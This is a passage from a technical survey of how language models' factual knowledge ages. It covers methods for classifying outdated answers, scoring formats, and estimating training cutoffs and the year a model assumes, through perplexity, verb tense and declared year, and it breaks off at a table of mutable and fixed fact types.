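Stale recall is harder to distinguish from obsolete-current. The examples suggest that the difference depends on whether the person named still held the position at the cutoff in September 2022. Thomas Tuchel, an example of stale recall, had left Paris Saint-Germain by the start of 2021, so the answer was already out of date. Tom Wolf, an example of obsolete-current, governed Pennsylvania until January 2023, so a model with perfect knowledge up to the cutoff would still name him. However, the paper also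 describes stale recall as naming a holder who was correct during training, which would fit Wolf as well.

The five states also leave some answers unclassified. Because the British premiership has drifted for this model, a correct answer of "Theresa May" for 2018 would fit none of the five as the paper's table defines them. An invented answer about a fact that has not drifted would not fit any of them either.

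A program assigns the states by comparing the first 25 tokens of the model's answer with the names and aliases in the timeline. This makes the result repeatable, but it can be wrong where Wikidata is incomplete. If Wikidata's editors had left out a former coach of NK Lokomotiva, a small Croatian club, the program would classify his name as an invented answer.

### Asking for the start date as well

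A correct name can also come from outdated knowledge. A model whose training data ended in 2020 would be right today if it named Donald Trump as president of the United States, but only because he returned to office in 2025. If we also asked when he took office, the answer "January 2017" would show that the name referred to his first term.

Kim and colleagues include this check in TDBench, their system for generating questions from dated tables. For questions about the present, they tell the model to give a name followed by "since" and the month and year, or to say "unsure". They then compute time accuracy, the share of the required dates that the response gives correctly:

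T(q) = (number of required dates correctly stated) / (number of dates required) × 100%

A question about a current officeholder requires only the start date, while one about someone who took office before one date and left after another requires both the start and end dates. A response that gets one of the two dates right scores 50%. A stricter measure gives credit only if the name and every required date are right.

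The table gives the results for questions about current facts taken from Wikipedia.

| Model | Name correct | Name and date correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.9% | 48.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 69.3% | 32.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.6% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2 72B | 62.7% | 34.1% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 49.6% | 26.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 47.5% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4 | 44.5% | 29.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 42.9% | 30.9% |
| Average | 56.9% | 35.2% |

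GPT-4o ranks first when only names are scored, but Llama 3.1 70B ranks first when the date counts too, and Gemma 2 falls from second to fourth. The average drop is even larger for questions about same-sex marriage laws, from 83.5% to 40.7%. Those questions ask whether something is legal or illegal, so a model can often guess the answer but not the date.

Kim and colleagues tested whether dates improve the judging itself by adding a request for a start date to the DyKnow questions and comparing the resulting labels with human judgement. They used an F1 score, which here combines the share of answers labelled correct that human checkers also accepted with the share of accepted answers that were labelled correct. With the date included, F1 for the "correct" label was 0.96, which they report as an improvement. Part of this gain may come from the standard itself, because they count a response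 as current only if both the name and the date are right. If the human checkers did the same, labels that ignored the date were bound to agree with them less.

A wrong date doesn't prove that the name is outdated, either. A model may correctly name Starmer as Sunak's successor but give the wrong month, or omit the date, which also counts as an error. Some mistakes come from the judge, the language model DeepSeek-R1-14B, which was right in 91.1% of the responses the researchers checked by hand. For example, it sometimes rejected "April 1993" for 28 April 1993. The gap between the two columns therefore overstates how often a model gives the right name despite outdated knowledge.

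### Free answers

In the tests described so far, the models wrote their own answers. This format is the closest to ordinary use and the only one in which a model can produce a name the researchers did not expect. But someone has to interpret the text, and a reply may contain more than one name.

Vietnam merged most of its provinces on 1 July 2025, reducing their number from 63 to 34. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models on addresses written in the old form, and reports separately how often each model gave only the new province and only the old one. At least 20 models had knowledge of the reform, but 14 of these gave only the new province in at most 11% of answers to undated questions. Those 14 models gave only the old province in 14% to 100% of answers. At the low end of that range, at least three quarters of the answers therefore fit neither category, perhaps because they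 named both provinces. A scorer that accepted any mention of the new province might mark many of these answers correct, while one that required the new province alone would mark them all wrong.

### Multiple choice

Multiple choice avoids the problem of interpretation because the researchers supply the possible answers. *When Facts Change* (Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues, 2025) compares multiple choice with free answers on evolveQA, a dataset of up to 922 questions per model. The questions come from announcements by two cloud-computing services, Amazon's AWS and Microsoft's Azure, and from World Health Organization reports on disease outbreaks. One question is how much data a particular storage device can transfer. The answer key depends on the model's stated cutoff, so a model does not lose marks for missing a later announcement.

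Across 12 models, accuracy was 12–51% with free answers and 53–76% with multiple choice. When a model's free answer was outdated, the model still chose the current option in 45% of cases for AWS, 41% for Azure and 32% for the outbreak reports. Nakshatri and colleagues conclude that the models had often stored the newer fact but failed to recall it without help.

Those percentages are weaker evidence than they appear. If there are four options, guessing alone would pick the current one 25% of the time. Multiple choice also raised scores by about the same amount on a control set of facts that had not changed.

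| Model, AWS questions | Changing facts: free answer → multiple choice | Unchanging facts: free answer → multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 29.6% → 60.0% | 55.4% → 82.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 27.0% → 63.3% | 46.4% → 82.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.4% → 61.8% | 20.3% → 67.5% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained about 36 percentage points in both cases, so most of the improvement seems to come from the easier format, not from an older answer no longer blocking a newer one.

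Nakshatri and colleagues used previously valid answers as wrong options where they could, and filled the rest with plausible alternatives. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on questions about AWS and the outbreak reports fell by 15% when the options included an outdated answer. A test whose wrong options were never true may therefore make a model look more up to date than it is.

Yes-or-no questions have their own bias, since a model may lean toward answering yes. On questions about facts that don't change, Gemma 3 4B said yes to about 81% of those where yes was correct and about 63% of those where it was wrong. A model therefore got credit only if it accepted the current fact and also rejected a false one.

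### Comparing the probabilities of names

Researchers with access to a model's probabilities can score candidate names instead of asking the model to write or choose one. The result depends on how they combine the probabilities of each name's tokens.

Take the transition from Theresa May to Boris Johnson and the undated question "Who is the head of government of the United Kingdom?" Suppose the model's vocabulary splits "Theresa" into two tokens, so that "Theresa May" has three tokens and "Boris Johnson" has two. The numbers below are invented.

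| Name | Log-probability of each token | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theresa May | −1.40, −0.01, −0.09 | −1.50 | −0.50 |
| Boris Johnson | −0.90, −0.30 | −1.20 | −0.60 |

The sum of the tokens' log-probabilities gives the probability of the whole name, about 22% for May and 30% for Johnson, so it favours Johnson, the newer answer. Length normalisation, which divides that sum by the number of tokens, favours May. If the model wrote its own answer by always choosing the most likely token, it would begin with "Boris", at 41%, rather than the first piece of "Theresa", at 25%. It would therefore give the newer answer in free text, even though length normalisation favours the older one.

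Scoring a name by the mean log-probability of its tokens avoids penalising long names, but it can favour a name that contains a predictable token. Once the model has written the first piece of "Theresa", the next is almost certain, so it barely lowers the sum and raises the mean. Hossain and colleagues use the mean, so when two names have close scores, their result may partly reflect how the model's vocabulary splits them into tokens. Comparing two names also cannot reveal an invented answer, whereas free text can.

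### Finding the date of an event

In *Time Awareness in Large Language Models*, Herel, Mikolov and colleagues (2024) score several dates for one event, rather than several names for one date. Their dataset has over 8,000 news headlines from 2018 to 2024, each with the date of the event. One event is Meta's launch of the social network Threads on 5 July 2023.

The TimeShift method puts a date in front of a headline, as in "It is 5 July, 2023", and computes the log-probability of the whole text. It first compares years. If the most likely year is correct, it compares the months within that year, and if the most likely month is also correct, it compares the days. The score includes the probability of the date itself, so a year that is common in training text has an advantage.

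The researchers chose the wording of the date by testing many versions on a tenth of the data with three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. With the best version, "It is {day} {month}, {year}.", the models gave the right year in 31.5% of cases, compared with 26.7% for a purely numerical format such as "2023-7-5:". Averaged over years, months and days, accuracy was 12.3% with the first format and 10.0% with the second.

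In the full test, the best model, Gemma-2 27B, picked the right year for 55.16% of events. If the candidates were the seven years the dataset covers, guessing would give about 14%. It then found the month in 42.09% of those cases and the day in 8.97% of the cases where the month was also right. Multiplying the three gives the share of events it dated exactly:

0.5516 × 0.4209 × 0.0897 ≈ 0.021

That is about 2%. The models' cutoffs limit these scores, since a model trained on data up to the end of 2023 cannot have learned of events in 2024.

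The 55.16% belongs to the base model, which has been through pretraining only. The instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests, scored 44.11%. Herel and colleagues found that base models scored higher than tuned ones in every model family they tested, though the size of the gap isn't always clear. For Llama-3.1 8B, the paper's text gives 38.17% for the base model and 33.05% for the tuned one, but its table lists 48.47% and 46.92%. The researchers suggest that tuning weakens a model's memory for dates.

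In DyKnow, by contrast, tuning raised the share of correct free-form answers from 57% to 76% for Llama-3 and from 48% to 62% for Mixtral, and made little difference for Llama-2 and Mistral. The two studies used different tasks, and Mousavi and colleagues gave the tuned models an extra instruction to answer with the name only. Even so, the contrast suggests a simpler explanation than lost knowledge, which is that tuning trains a model to answer questions, while TimeShift measures how well it predicts raw text. Any ranking of base and tuned models should therefore be reported with the test format used.

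### Rewording the question

Herel and colleagues also wrote four paraphrases of each headline and measured stability, the probability that a model dates a paraphrase correctly given that it dated the original correctly:

S = P(paraphrase correct | original correct)

They report that even large models often failed this test.

Requiring the original answer to be correct matters because a model can be consistently wrong. In *Temporally Consistent Factuality Probing for Large Language Models*, Bajpai, Goyal and colleagues (2024) asked models with 6 to 13 billion parameters to complete sentences such as "Meteora was released by Linkin Park immediately after" with the name of the preceding album. GPT-J gave the same answer to 65% of paraphrase pairs, but its accuracy was below 4%. Agreement between wordings is therefore weak evidence of whether an answer is current, outdated or invented.

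Models have difficulty with exact dates in free answers as well as under the log-probability scoring used in TimeShift. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025), a later paper, tested six models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4, and chose the scoring method for each task by its agreement with human judgement. When the questions asked for the exact day of an event instead of the year, accuracy fell by 27% for GPT-4 and by 75% for Llama 3.1.

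Wallat and colleagues also found that the position of a date matters much less than how it is expressed. Moving "in 2019" from the end of a question to the beginning raised the share of correct answers by 0.6% to 4.8% of its original value. Replacing the year with a relative expression such as "5 years ago" lowered it by 28% to 50%, although all the models could work out which year was meant. For Llama 3.1, the share fell from 26.3% to 13.2%. The score for relative dates counted only questions that a model answered correctly in both forms, so it could not rise even if the relative wording helped with some questions. The drop therefore includes ordinary variation between wordings as well as any difficulty with relative dates.

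## Where a model's knowledge stops and which year it answers for

Three dates describe how old a language model's knowledge is, and they can be years apart. The first is the cutoff the developer states. The second is the effective cutoff for a source such as Wikipedia, which is the date of the version the model predicts best. The third is the assumed year, which is the year the model answers for when a question names no date. For example, a model with a stated cutoff of September 2022 might best predict Wikipedia pages as they stood in early 2020, and still answer "Theresa May" when asked who is prime minister, as if the year were 2018.

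### Stated cutoffs

Developers publish a cutoff mainly to warn users that answers about later events may be wrong. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that the cutoff does not guarantee that the training data contains nothing later, and that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past it. The release date is a firmer limit, since a model cannot have learned in training about events after its release. After release, a developer can still add newer information to the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message.

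Some developers don't publish a cutoff date. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), which compares what models know about dated facts with what they claim to know, found none for DeepSeek-V3.2. Published dates can also differ. *ORQA* gives June 2025 for GPT-5.4, but *Re-Search* (2026) gives August 2025. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, *Re-Search* reports about May 2025 from the developer's summary of its training data and July 2025 from an outside audit of the model's behaviour. A date from a published table may therefore be wrong by a couple of months.

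### Perplexity across versions of a page

*Dated Data* defined the effective cutoff and proposed a way to estimate it without access to the training data. The method relies on models predicting text more easily when it resembles their training data. For example, in 2020 Wikipedia's page on Boris Johnson described him as prime minister, and in 2023 it described him as a former prime minister. If a model predicts the 2020 wording more easily, its training data probably contained more text like that version.

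The group measured ease of prediction by perplexity, which comes from the mean log-probability of the tokens in a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ log p(tokenᵢ | preceding tokens))

Here N is the number of tokens. Lower perplexity means the text is easier for the model to predict. A mean log-probability of −2.3 gives a perplexity of about 10, so the model is about as uncertain at each token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones.

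The method has four steps:

1. Take about 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia pages and collect a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023, which makes 85 versions per page.
2. Compute the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version.
3. For each month, discard the highest and lowest 2.5% of the values and average the rest. This removes oddities, such as a page that for one month contained only a redirect.
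4. Rescale the monthly averages so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The month at 0 is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

If the averages run from 8 to 10, for example, a month that averages 8.5 gets a rescaled value of 0.25. Rescaling lets researchers compare when different models reach their minimum, even if one model predicts all text better than another. Some curves stay low for a long stretch instead of reaching a sharp minimum, so the group advises treating the effective cutoff as a spread of dates.

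The estimate matched the training data for Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J, which were all trained on the Pile. Their perplexity was lowest on Wikipedia text from around March 2020, the date of the Pile's Wikipedia copy. For RedPajama the minimum was in mid-2019, although its training data includes a Wikipedia copy from March 2023. For FalconRW, trained on web pages collected up to February 2023, the minimum was around January 2020. Its training data excluded Wikipedia's own site, so the model must have learned the text from other sites that had copied it.

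The group also tested models whose training data is not public. Like RedPajama, Llama 2 and Mistral had early effective cutoffs for Wikipedia. The cutoff for Google's Gemma was much later, at roughly 2021. Nobody outside the companies can check these estimates against the data, and the group describes them as speculation. Among the models they could check, size made little difference. The smallest Pythia model had a more irregular curve than the largest, but both curves reached their minimum in the same place. The results also held with as few as 100 pages per month.

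The group also tested models whose web data ends in 2020 on 500 *New York Times* articles for each month from January 2016 to July 2020. Perplexity rose in early 2020, about when the web data stopped. Because newspaper articles rarely change after publication, the curve for news shows where coverage ends, whereas the curve for Wikipedia shows which of many versions dominates the training data. A model can therefore know about events after its effective cutoff on Wikipedia. RedPajama's is 2019, but the model may well have learned that Liz Truss resigned in 2022 while still predicting the 2019 wording of most Wikipedia pages more easily.

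### Why older copies dominate

To explain the early dates, the Johns Hopkins group searched nearly four trillion tokens of public training data for copies of the same pages. For each page, they took the ten closest search results, kept those that differed from some monthly version by less than 20% of their length, and assigned each copy to the month it resembled most. In RedPajama's data, over 80% of the copies came from before 2023. The model's perplexity was lowest around the dates of the most common versions.

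One cause is Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages from which many developers take most of their text. A 2023 crawl collects whatever is online then, including copies of Wikipedia pages that other sites made years earlier and never updated. The group found versions going back to 2016 in recent crawls. A developer who adds a new crawl to update a model therefore also adds more old text.

The other cause is that deduplication, the removal of repeated text, is incomplete. FalconRW's data contains two versions of the page on the Qing dynasty that differ only in their footnote numbers, which was enough for both to pass the filter. RedPajama's crawl data contains the page on the actor Adam Sandler ten times. Wikipedia's own copy from March 2023 appears only once, so repeated older versions outnumber it.

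Better deduplication alone would not fix the problem. The Pile's developers deliberately included their March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. When the Johns Hopkins group tested a version of Pythia trained on a deduplicated Pile, the sharp minimum disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier. Repetition was the reason the Pile models had matched their Wikipedia date. To make a model reflect a chosen date, a developer may have to repeat text from that date as well as remove older copies.

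### Dating closed models from their answers

The perplexity method needs a model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) uses only the model's answers. The researchers used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to draft about 8,400 questions from news reports published between 2021 and 2025. They checked these by hand and kept 1,713 whose answers were hard to predict, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. DeepSeek-V3 also scores each tested model's answer 0, 1 or 2 by comparing it with the correct one.

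The researchers order the scores by event date and use an algorithm called PELT to find abrupt changes in the average. PELT divides the series into segments whose scores stay close to the segment's mean, and adds a penalty for each division so that a short run of bad answers does not count as a break. Unlike the search for a single minimum, PELT can find several breaks in one model's scores.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Breaks found | Refusals after last break |
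|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | 32% |

The last break is within three months of the stated cutoff for the first three models but ten months early for GPT-OSS-120B. (Here, too, published dates differ slightly, since *Re-Search* gives June 2024 for that model.)

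Refusals make the breaks harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of the questions about events after December 2024. A model trained to decline questions about recent events would score lower on them even if it had stored the answers. GPT-OSS-120B still attempted about two thirds of the later questions, so refusals explain less of its drop in score.

Pęzik and colleagues found breaks between 19 and 26 February 2023 for models from four developers: Claude Sonnet 4, Gemma 3 27B, Kimi K2 from Moonshot and two versions of Mistral Medium. They suggest that the February break may separate two phases of training, but four companies are unlikely to have ended a training phase in the same week. Perhaps the questions became harder at that point, or less news text was available to all four companies.

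*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compares models with different cutoffs. The researchers asked the models to forecast events from before and after their cutoffs and told them to act as if they did not know the earlier outcomes. They measured error by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). GPT-5.1's error jumped by about 0.13 at September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2's by about 0.17 at January 2025. If harder questions had caused the jumps, both models' errors would have risen at the same time.

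Human forecasters did about equally well on the two groups of questions, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243. The models' average error rose from 0.11 before the cutoff to 0.24 after it, barely better than the 0.25 that a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. The study's cutoffs therefore seem to fit these two models well.

### Which year an undated answer fits

A model may have stored a recent fact but not give it when the question has no date. Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Set the Clock* using TAQA, a dataset of 20,148 questions. They extracted dated tables from Wikipedia, had GPT-4 write questions about individual columns, and kept only questions with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. One question is which team won the UEFA Europa League, and its answer for 2022 is Eintracht Frankfurt. In a manual check of 200 questions, 92.5%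 were correct.

The questions do not mention a year. The researchers use token-level F1 to compare each answer with the correct answer for every year from 2000 to 2023, then plot the scores by year. The scores peak at the year that the model's answers fit best overall. For the largest Llama 2 model, which has 70 billion parameters and a stated cutoff of September 2022, that year was 2019.

The model's answers are scattered over many years, and 2019 is only the year with the most matches, so this does not mean that the model answers every question as if it were 2019. Its F1 was 17.2 against the answers for 2022 and 55.9 when each answer could match the correct one for any year. Much of that difference comes from outdated answers, but some is unavoidable because the test questions have an average of 17 different answers, which gives a vague or lucky reply many chances to match one.

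Zhao and colleagues then tried to make the model answer for a target year. Their simplest method was to add "as of year 2022" to the prompt, a date cue like the one Hossain and colleagues use, along with five example questions and their answers for that year. They also fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on 5,000 questions for which it had sometimes produced the target year's answer when sampled ten times, training it to give that answer. Neither the training questions nor the test questions mentioned the year.

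A third method, adaptive fine-tuning, allowed for gaps in the model's knowledge. For each training question, the researchers started at 2022 and worked backwards until they found a year whose answer the model could produce. They trained the model to name that year and then give the answer for that year.

| Llama 2 70B | F1 for 2021 | F1 for 2022 | F1 for best-matching year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 19.8 | 17.2 | 55.9 |
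| Prompted for 2022 | 23.9 | 27.4 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuned to 2022 | 23.7 | 27.9 | 55.4 |
| Fine-tuned to 2021 | 29.2 | 20.8 | 56.7 |
| Adaptive fine-tuning | 23.5 | 25.7 | 57.9 |

Fine-tuning the model to answer for 2022 raised its score for that year by 62%, to 27.9, which is still low. The score for the best-matching year barely changed, which is good evidence that fine-tuning changed which stored answers the model gave and taught it few new ones. The gain was also no larger for test questions that resembled the training questions.

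Two further experiments ruled out the explanation that the model had merely learned the answer format. In one, the researchers fine-tuned it on the same kind of questions with answers from random years, which did not move it towards the present. In the other, they fine-tuned it on Natural Questions, a benchmark from 2019, and the peak moved to 2017. The researchers suggest that many of the benchmark's answers reflect the world at about that time. Ordinary fine-tuning on an old dataset may therefore unintentionally make a model's undated answers older.

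Stating only the year in the prompt raised the model's score for 2022 from 17.2 to 24.4. Giving five examples with answers from 2022, without stating the year, raised it to 27.6, slightly higher than with both the year and the examples. Apparently, a few facts from 2022 were enough to make the model give other answers from the same time.

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the model to different years and scored each against its own year. The copy for 2019 did best, and the copies for 2010 and 2015 also did better than those for 2022 and 2023. Fine-tuning to 2010 raised the score for that year to 2.8 times its original value. The researchers suspect that Llama 2's training data contains too little about recent events, though they could not count the text directly because that data is not public. Their explanation fits the Johns Hopkins findings, because people keep writing about an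 event for years, and a training collection that ends in 2022 contains only the first months of writing about that year.

TAQA's answers change almost every year on average, and many are winners or records. An office holder who serves five years has much more time to appear in the training data than the winner of a yearly competition, so the 2019 peak may not apply to questions about offices.

### Reading a year from verb tense

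Researchers can also estimate a model's assumed year without asking for any changing fact. van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, a study from Stanford University, gave models the words "In 1960 there" and looked at the next verb. A writer in 2023 would continue with "was" or "were" for 1960, but with "will" for 2040. The year at which a model changes from past to present or future tense shows when it "expects" the text to have been written. (TimeShift, by contrast, dates past events.)

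For each year, the researchers compare the total probability of "was" and "were" with that of "is", "are" and "will". The tense-based year is the first year in which the past tense has the lower total. For example, if a model gives the past tense 55% and the other forms 38% after "In 2021 there", but 41% and 52% after "In 2022 there", its tense-based year is 2022. These five verbs received over 90% of the probability on average, so the measure covers most of what the model might write next.

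The Stanford group tested 13 base models with 1 to 20 billion parameters and compared the results with those of the perplexity method. The table shows eight of the models.

| Model | Training data ends | Perplexity estimate | Tense-based year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | September 2020 | March 2020 | 2020 |
| GPT-J 6B | September 2020 | March 2020 | 2019 |
| OLMo 7B | February or March 2023 | February or March 2020 | 2022 |
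| FalconRW 7B | January or February 2023 | January 2020 | 2021 |
| RedPajama 7B | June 2023 | June 2019 | 2021 |
| OLMo 2 1B | December 2023 | October 2018 | 2023 |
| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 | September 2018 | 2024 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | May 2019 | 2022 |

Across all 13 models, the year estimated from tense differed from the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for the estimate from perplexity. The advantage comes mostly from the eight newer models, for which tense was off by just over one year and perplexity by about four. For the five models trained on the Pile, tense was off by about five months and perplexity by six.

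The comparison is somewhat unfair to the perplexity method, because the Johns Hopkins group designed it to find which version of Wikipedia a model matches best. An estimate of 2019 for RedPajama may be correct in that sense, since most of its Wikipedia copies are old. The end dates are also uncertain. *Dated Data* puts RedPajama's last web crawl in January 2023 and its Wikipedia copy in March, whereas the Stanford table gives June.

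An average error of 0.85 years is only about 0.3 years better than always guessing 2023, which would give an average error of about 1.15 years because five of the 13 cutoffs fall in 2020 and eight in 2023. Unlike a constant guess, though, the tense method separates the two groups, giving 2019 or 2020 for all the Pile models and 2021 or later for all the others. A stronger test would need models with cutoffs spread over more years.

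van Adrichem and colleagues also tried adding a month, as in "In 2022 March there". This lowered the average error to 0.75 years, or nine months. Over half of the remaining error came from OLMo 2 7B, for which the method gave January 2029. Without that model, the average would be under five months.

### Where the tense-based year comes from

The researchers could compare the tense-based year with the training text for OLMo 2 because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, published the data. The institute trained the models first on a large collection of web text and then on a smaller, better selected one. After the first stage, the tense-based year was 2021 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 2022 for the 7-billion-parameter model. After the second, it was 2023 and 2024, respectively.

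The researchers then counted how often each tense directly followed "In [year] there" in samples of the two collections. Applying the same rule to these counts gave 2020 for the first collection and 2024 for the second. Counting years and verbs anywhere in the same sentence gave 2017 and 2023. The year implied by the model's choice of tense therefore seems to follow patterns in its training text, and newer text at the end of training can change it.

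The researchers also looked for where in OLMo 2 7B the year affects the tense. They used distributed alignment search, a form of activation patching that replaces only a small part of a vector. The method learns a single direction in the residual stream. The researchers then copied the value along that direction from a run with, say, 2040 into a run with 1960 and checked whether "was" changed to "will".

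They found such a direction at the last token of the year, from layer 4 to layer 22. With a random direction, the model gave the expected tense in only 14% of pairs, those where both years required the same tense. In the early layers, the swap also worked when the number came from a sum such as "2000 − 100 + 1492", so the direction there apparently encodes numbers that look like years. In later layers, numbers from sums no longer had this effect.

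The year inferred from a model's choice of tense depends on the prompt containing a year in digits. The Stanford group also tried 29 phrases that name an event without its date, such as "During the Edward Snowden NSA surveillance revelations, there". Models that worked out the date before choosing a tense should have used "will" for future events, but they favored the past tense throughout, even for the 2028 Los Angeles Olympics. A model may reliably associate "2028" with the future tense without applying that association to an event that will take place in 2028.

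### Asking a model what year it is

The most obvious way to find which year a model assumes is to ask it. Van Adrichem and colleagues used ten prompts, such as "Today, the year is" for base models and "As of today, what is the year?" for fine-tuned ones, and averaged the answers to get what can be called the declared year.

Before fine-tuning, the year OLMo 2 gave varied between prompts. The smaller model's average was 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years between prompts, and the larger model's was 2016, with a standard deviation of 3.8 years. After fine-tuning, both answered 2023 to every prompt. The probability they assigned to 2023 rose from about 6% to 60% for the smaller model and 53% for the larger.

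The fine-tuning data determined which year the model gave. In the data the Allen Institute used, 2023 was the most common year. When the researchers removed every example that contained a number of 1000 or more, the smaller model still gave one consistent answer, but it was 2021, so the consistency seems to come from learning to follow instructions. When they instead added 200 to every year in the data, the model answered 2223.

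A model's own statement about its cutoff probably deserves the same suspicion. Pęzik and colleagues report that Grok-4 gave its cutoff as November 2023, a year before the one its developer states, and that GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021. Zhao and colleagues list September 2021 as the cutoff of an early ChatGPT model, so GPT-OSS-120B may have repeated a date from text about that older model.

The researchers found no common place inside OLMo 2 7B for the declared year. They switched off (ablated) attention or MLP outputs in five layers at a time and measured the effect on the predicted year. The layers and tokens that mattered changed with the wording of the question. The first token often mattered most, even when it had nothing to do with time. These experiments covered only four types of prompt in one model, and ablation could have missed a shared mechanism.

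### Telling a model the year

Developers often put the date in an assistant's system prompt. To test the effect, the Stanford group wrote "The current year is" followed by each year from 1900 to 2250, and measured the declared year and the tense-based year. They used OLMo 2 1B, which they had fine-tuned with a system prompt of this kind.

The year the model gave as the current year matched the prompt for 94.6% of the 351 years tested. The year implied by its verb tenses matched for 1.7% and always fell between 2019 and 2030. If the prompt sets the year as 1988, the model will give 1988 as the current year but still use the past tense for 2005, as in "In 2005 there was". Without the special fine-tuning, the year it gave matched for 50.7% of years and the year implied by its tenses for 1.4%.

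The researchers also tried to change the year by altering the model's weights. They fine-tuned eight copies of the model on data with shifted years and used two editing methods, ROME for the declared year and a related method, MEMIT, for the tense. The table shows results for two of the eight target years.

| Method | Target 1988: declared / tense-based | Target 2041: declared / tense-based |
|---|---|---|
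| Year in system prompt | 1988 / 2022 | 2041 / 2024 |
| Fine-tuning on shifted years | 1988 / 2020 | 2041 / 2040 |
| Edit of the declared year | 1988 / 2023 | 2041 / 2020 |
| Edit of the tense | 2023 / 1988 | 2023 / 2041 |

Editing the tense brought the tense-based year within six years of each of the eight targets, but the declared year stayed at 2022 or 2023. Fine-tuning came closest to changing both years, though only for some targets. It moved the tense-based year to 2050 when the target was 2058, but left it at 2022 when the target was 2223.

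The gap between the declared year and the tense-based year was smaller in some newer models. With the year in the system prompt, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-9B always declared the right year, but the tense-based year matched in 53.3% of cases for the 27B model and only 1.1% for the 9B model. Size alone did not predict the result, since Gemma 3 27B did worse than Gemma 3 12B on both measures. The 1.7% figure therefore describes one small model, although none of the 12 models compared reliably shifted its tense-based year to match the prompt.

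The experiment does not show whether telling a model the year changes whom it names as prime minister. The results from Zhao and colleagues suggest that stating the year changes the facts a model gives more readily than its grammar, because doing so raised Llama 2's score for 2022 by a relative 40% or so. A model could give up-to-date names in sentences whose tenses still fit its training data.

### Dating a model by its office holders

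If a model names Boris Johnson as British prime minister, Angela Merkel as German chancellor and Joe Biden as US president, all three answers fit the period from 20 January to 8 December 2021. Answers can show which period a model answers for only if they all fit a common date. If the model named David Cameron instead of Johnson, no date would fit all three, because Cameron left office in 2016, before Biden became president.

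van Adrichem and colleagues tested this idea with 18 recurring facts. Six were about office holders: the American president and vice-president, the German chancellor, the Brazilian president and the prime ministers of Britain and Italy. The others included Nobel prizes, Olympic hosts and the Chinese zodiac. They asked about each in three wordings, such as "The most recent Prime Minister of the United Kingdom is", and marked the answers of both OLMo 2 models by hand. An answer counted as current if it was right on at least one day of 2023, the year in which the training data ends.

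Even with this generous rule, only 4% of the base models' answers were current, while 81% were outdated and 15% were invented. The years implied by the outdated answers varied widely from fact to fact. The fine-tuned models refused 54% of the questions and invented 5% of their answers. The answers they did give were closer to 2023, but these also matched different years.

The same base models had tense-based years of 2023 and 2024, so their training data included recent text. The difference probably arises because the training data contains many sentences that link a year to a tense but relatively few about any one office, and those mention several holders. For each office, a model may therefore name the holder it associates most strongly with the question, and these holders can come from different years.

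The test covers only two small models from one family, so the low share of current answers may not apply to other models. Llama-3 8B and GPT-4 gave current answers much more often in DyKnow, although Mousavi and colleagues asked different questions and counted the best of three answers. Answers from larger or better trained models may therefore be more useful for dating their knowledge.

A recent name is better evidence of where a model's knowledge stops than an old one. A model that names Rishi Sunak as prime minister has probably learned from text written in late October 2022 or later, although it could have guessed, since he had stood for the party leadership that summer. A model that names Boris Johnson may also have learned that Sunak became prime minister. Undated questions about office holders therefore tend to make a model's knowledge look older than it is.

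Adding a year to each question helps, but a model that knows nothing after 2021 can still be right about 2023 if the office did not change hands. To avoid mistaking such answers for newer knowledge, researchers can group changes of officeholder by date and ask about the new holder in each. If a model usually names people who took office in early 2022 but rarely those who took office in 2023, its knowledge of such facts probably ends between those dates. The drop in accuracy may be gradual, because the newest holders have had the least time to appear in the training data.

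## Whether a model's activations mark facts that change

A language model trained up to September 2022 may answer "Boris Johnson" when asked for the British prime minister and "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. Both answers look equally confident, but only the first is likely to be out of date. Researchers have searched models' activations for a signal that distinguishes the two kinds of fact, because a system could use it to decide when to warn the user or search the web.

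The evidence that a model's activations show whether a fact is mutable is much stronger than the evidence that they show whether it has changed since the model's cutoff. To represent mutability, a model need only have learned that countries replace their prime ministers far more often than their capitals. Its activations would show change since the cutoff only if they distinguished the British premiership from an equally changeable office that still has the holder it had in September 2022.

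### Mutable and fixed kinds of fact

Fierro and colleagues tested the first claim with MuLan, a dataset of about 47,000 questions on 35 Wikidata relations. They sorted the relations into three classes.

| Class | Relations | Questions | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, one answer | 12 | 17,000 | Place of birth, capital, native language |
| Fixed, several answers | 10 | 13,000 | Bordering countries, awards, instruments played |
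| Mutable | 13 | 17,000 | Head of government, head coach, employer |

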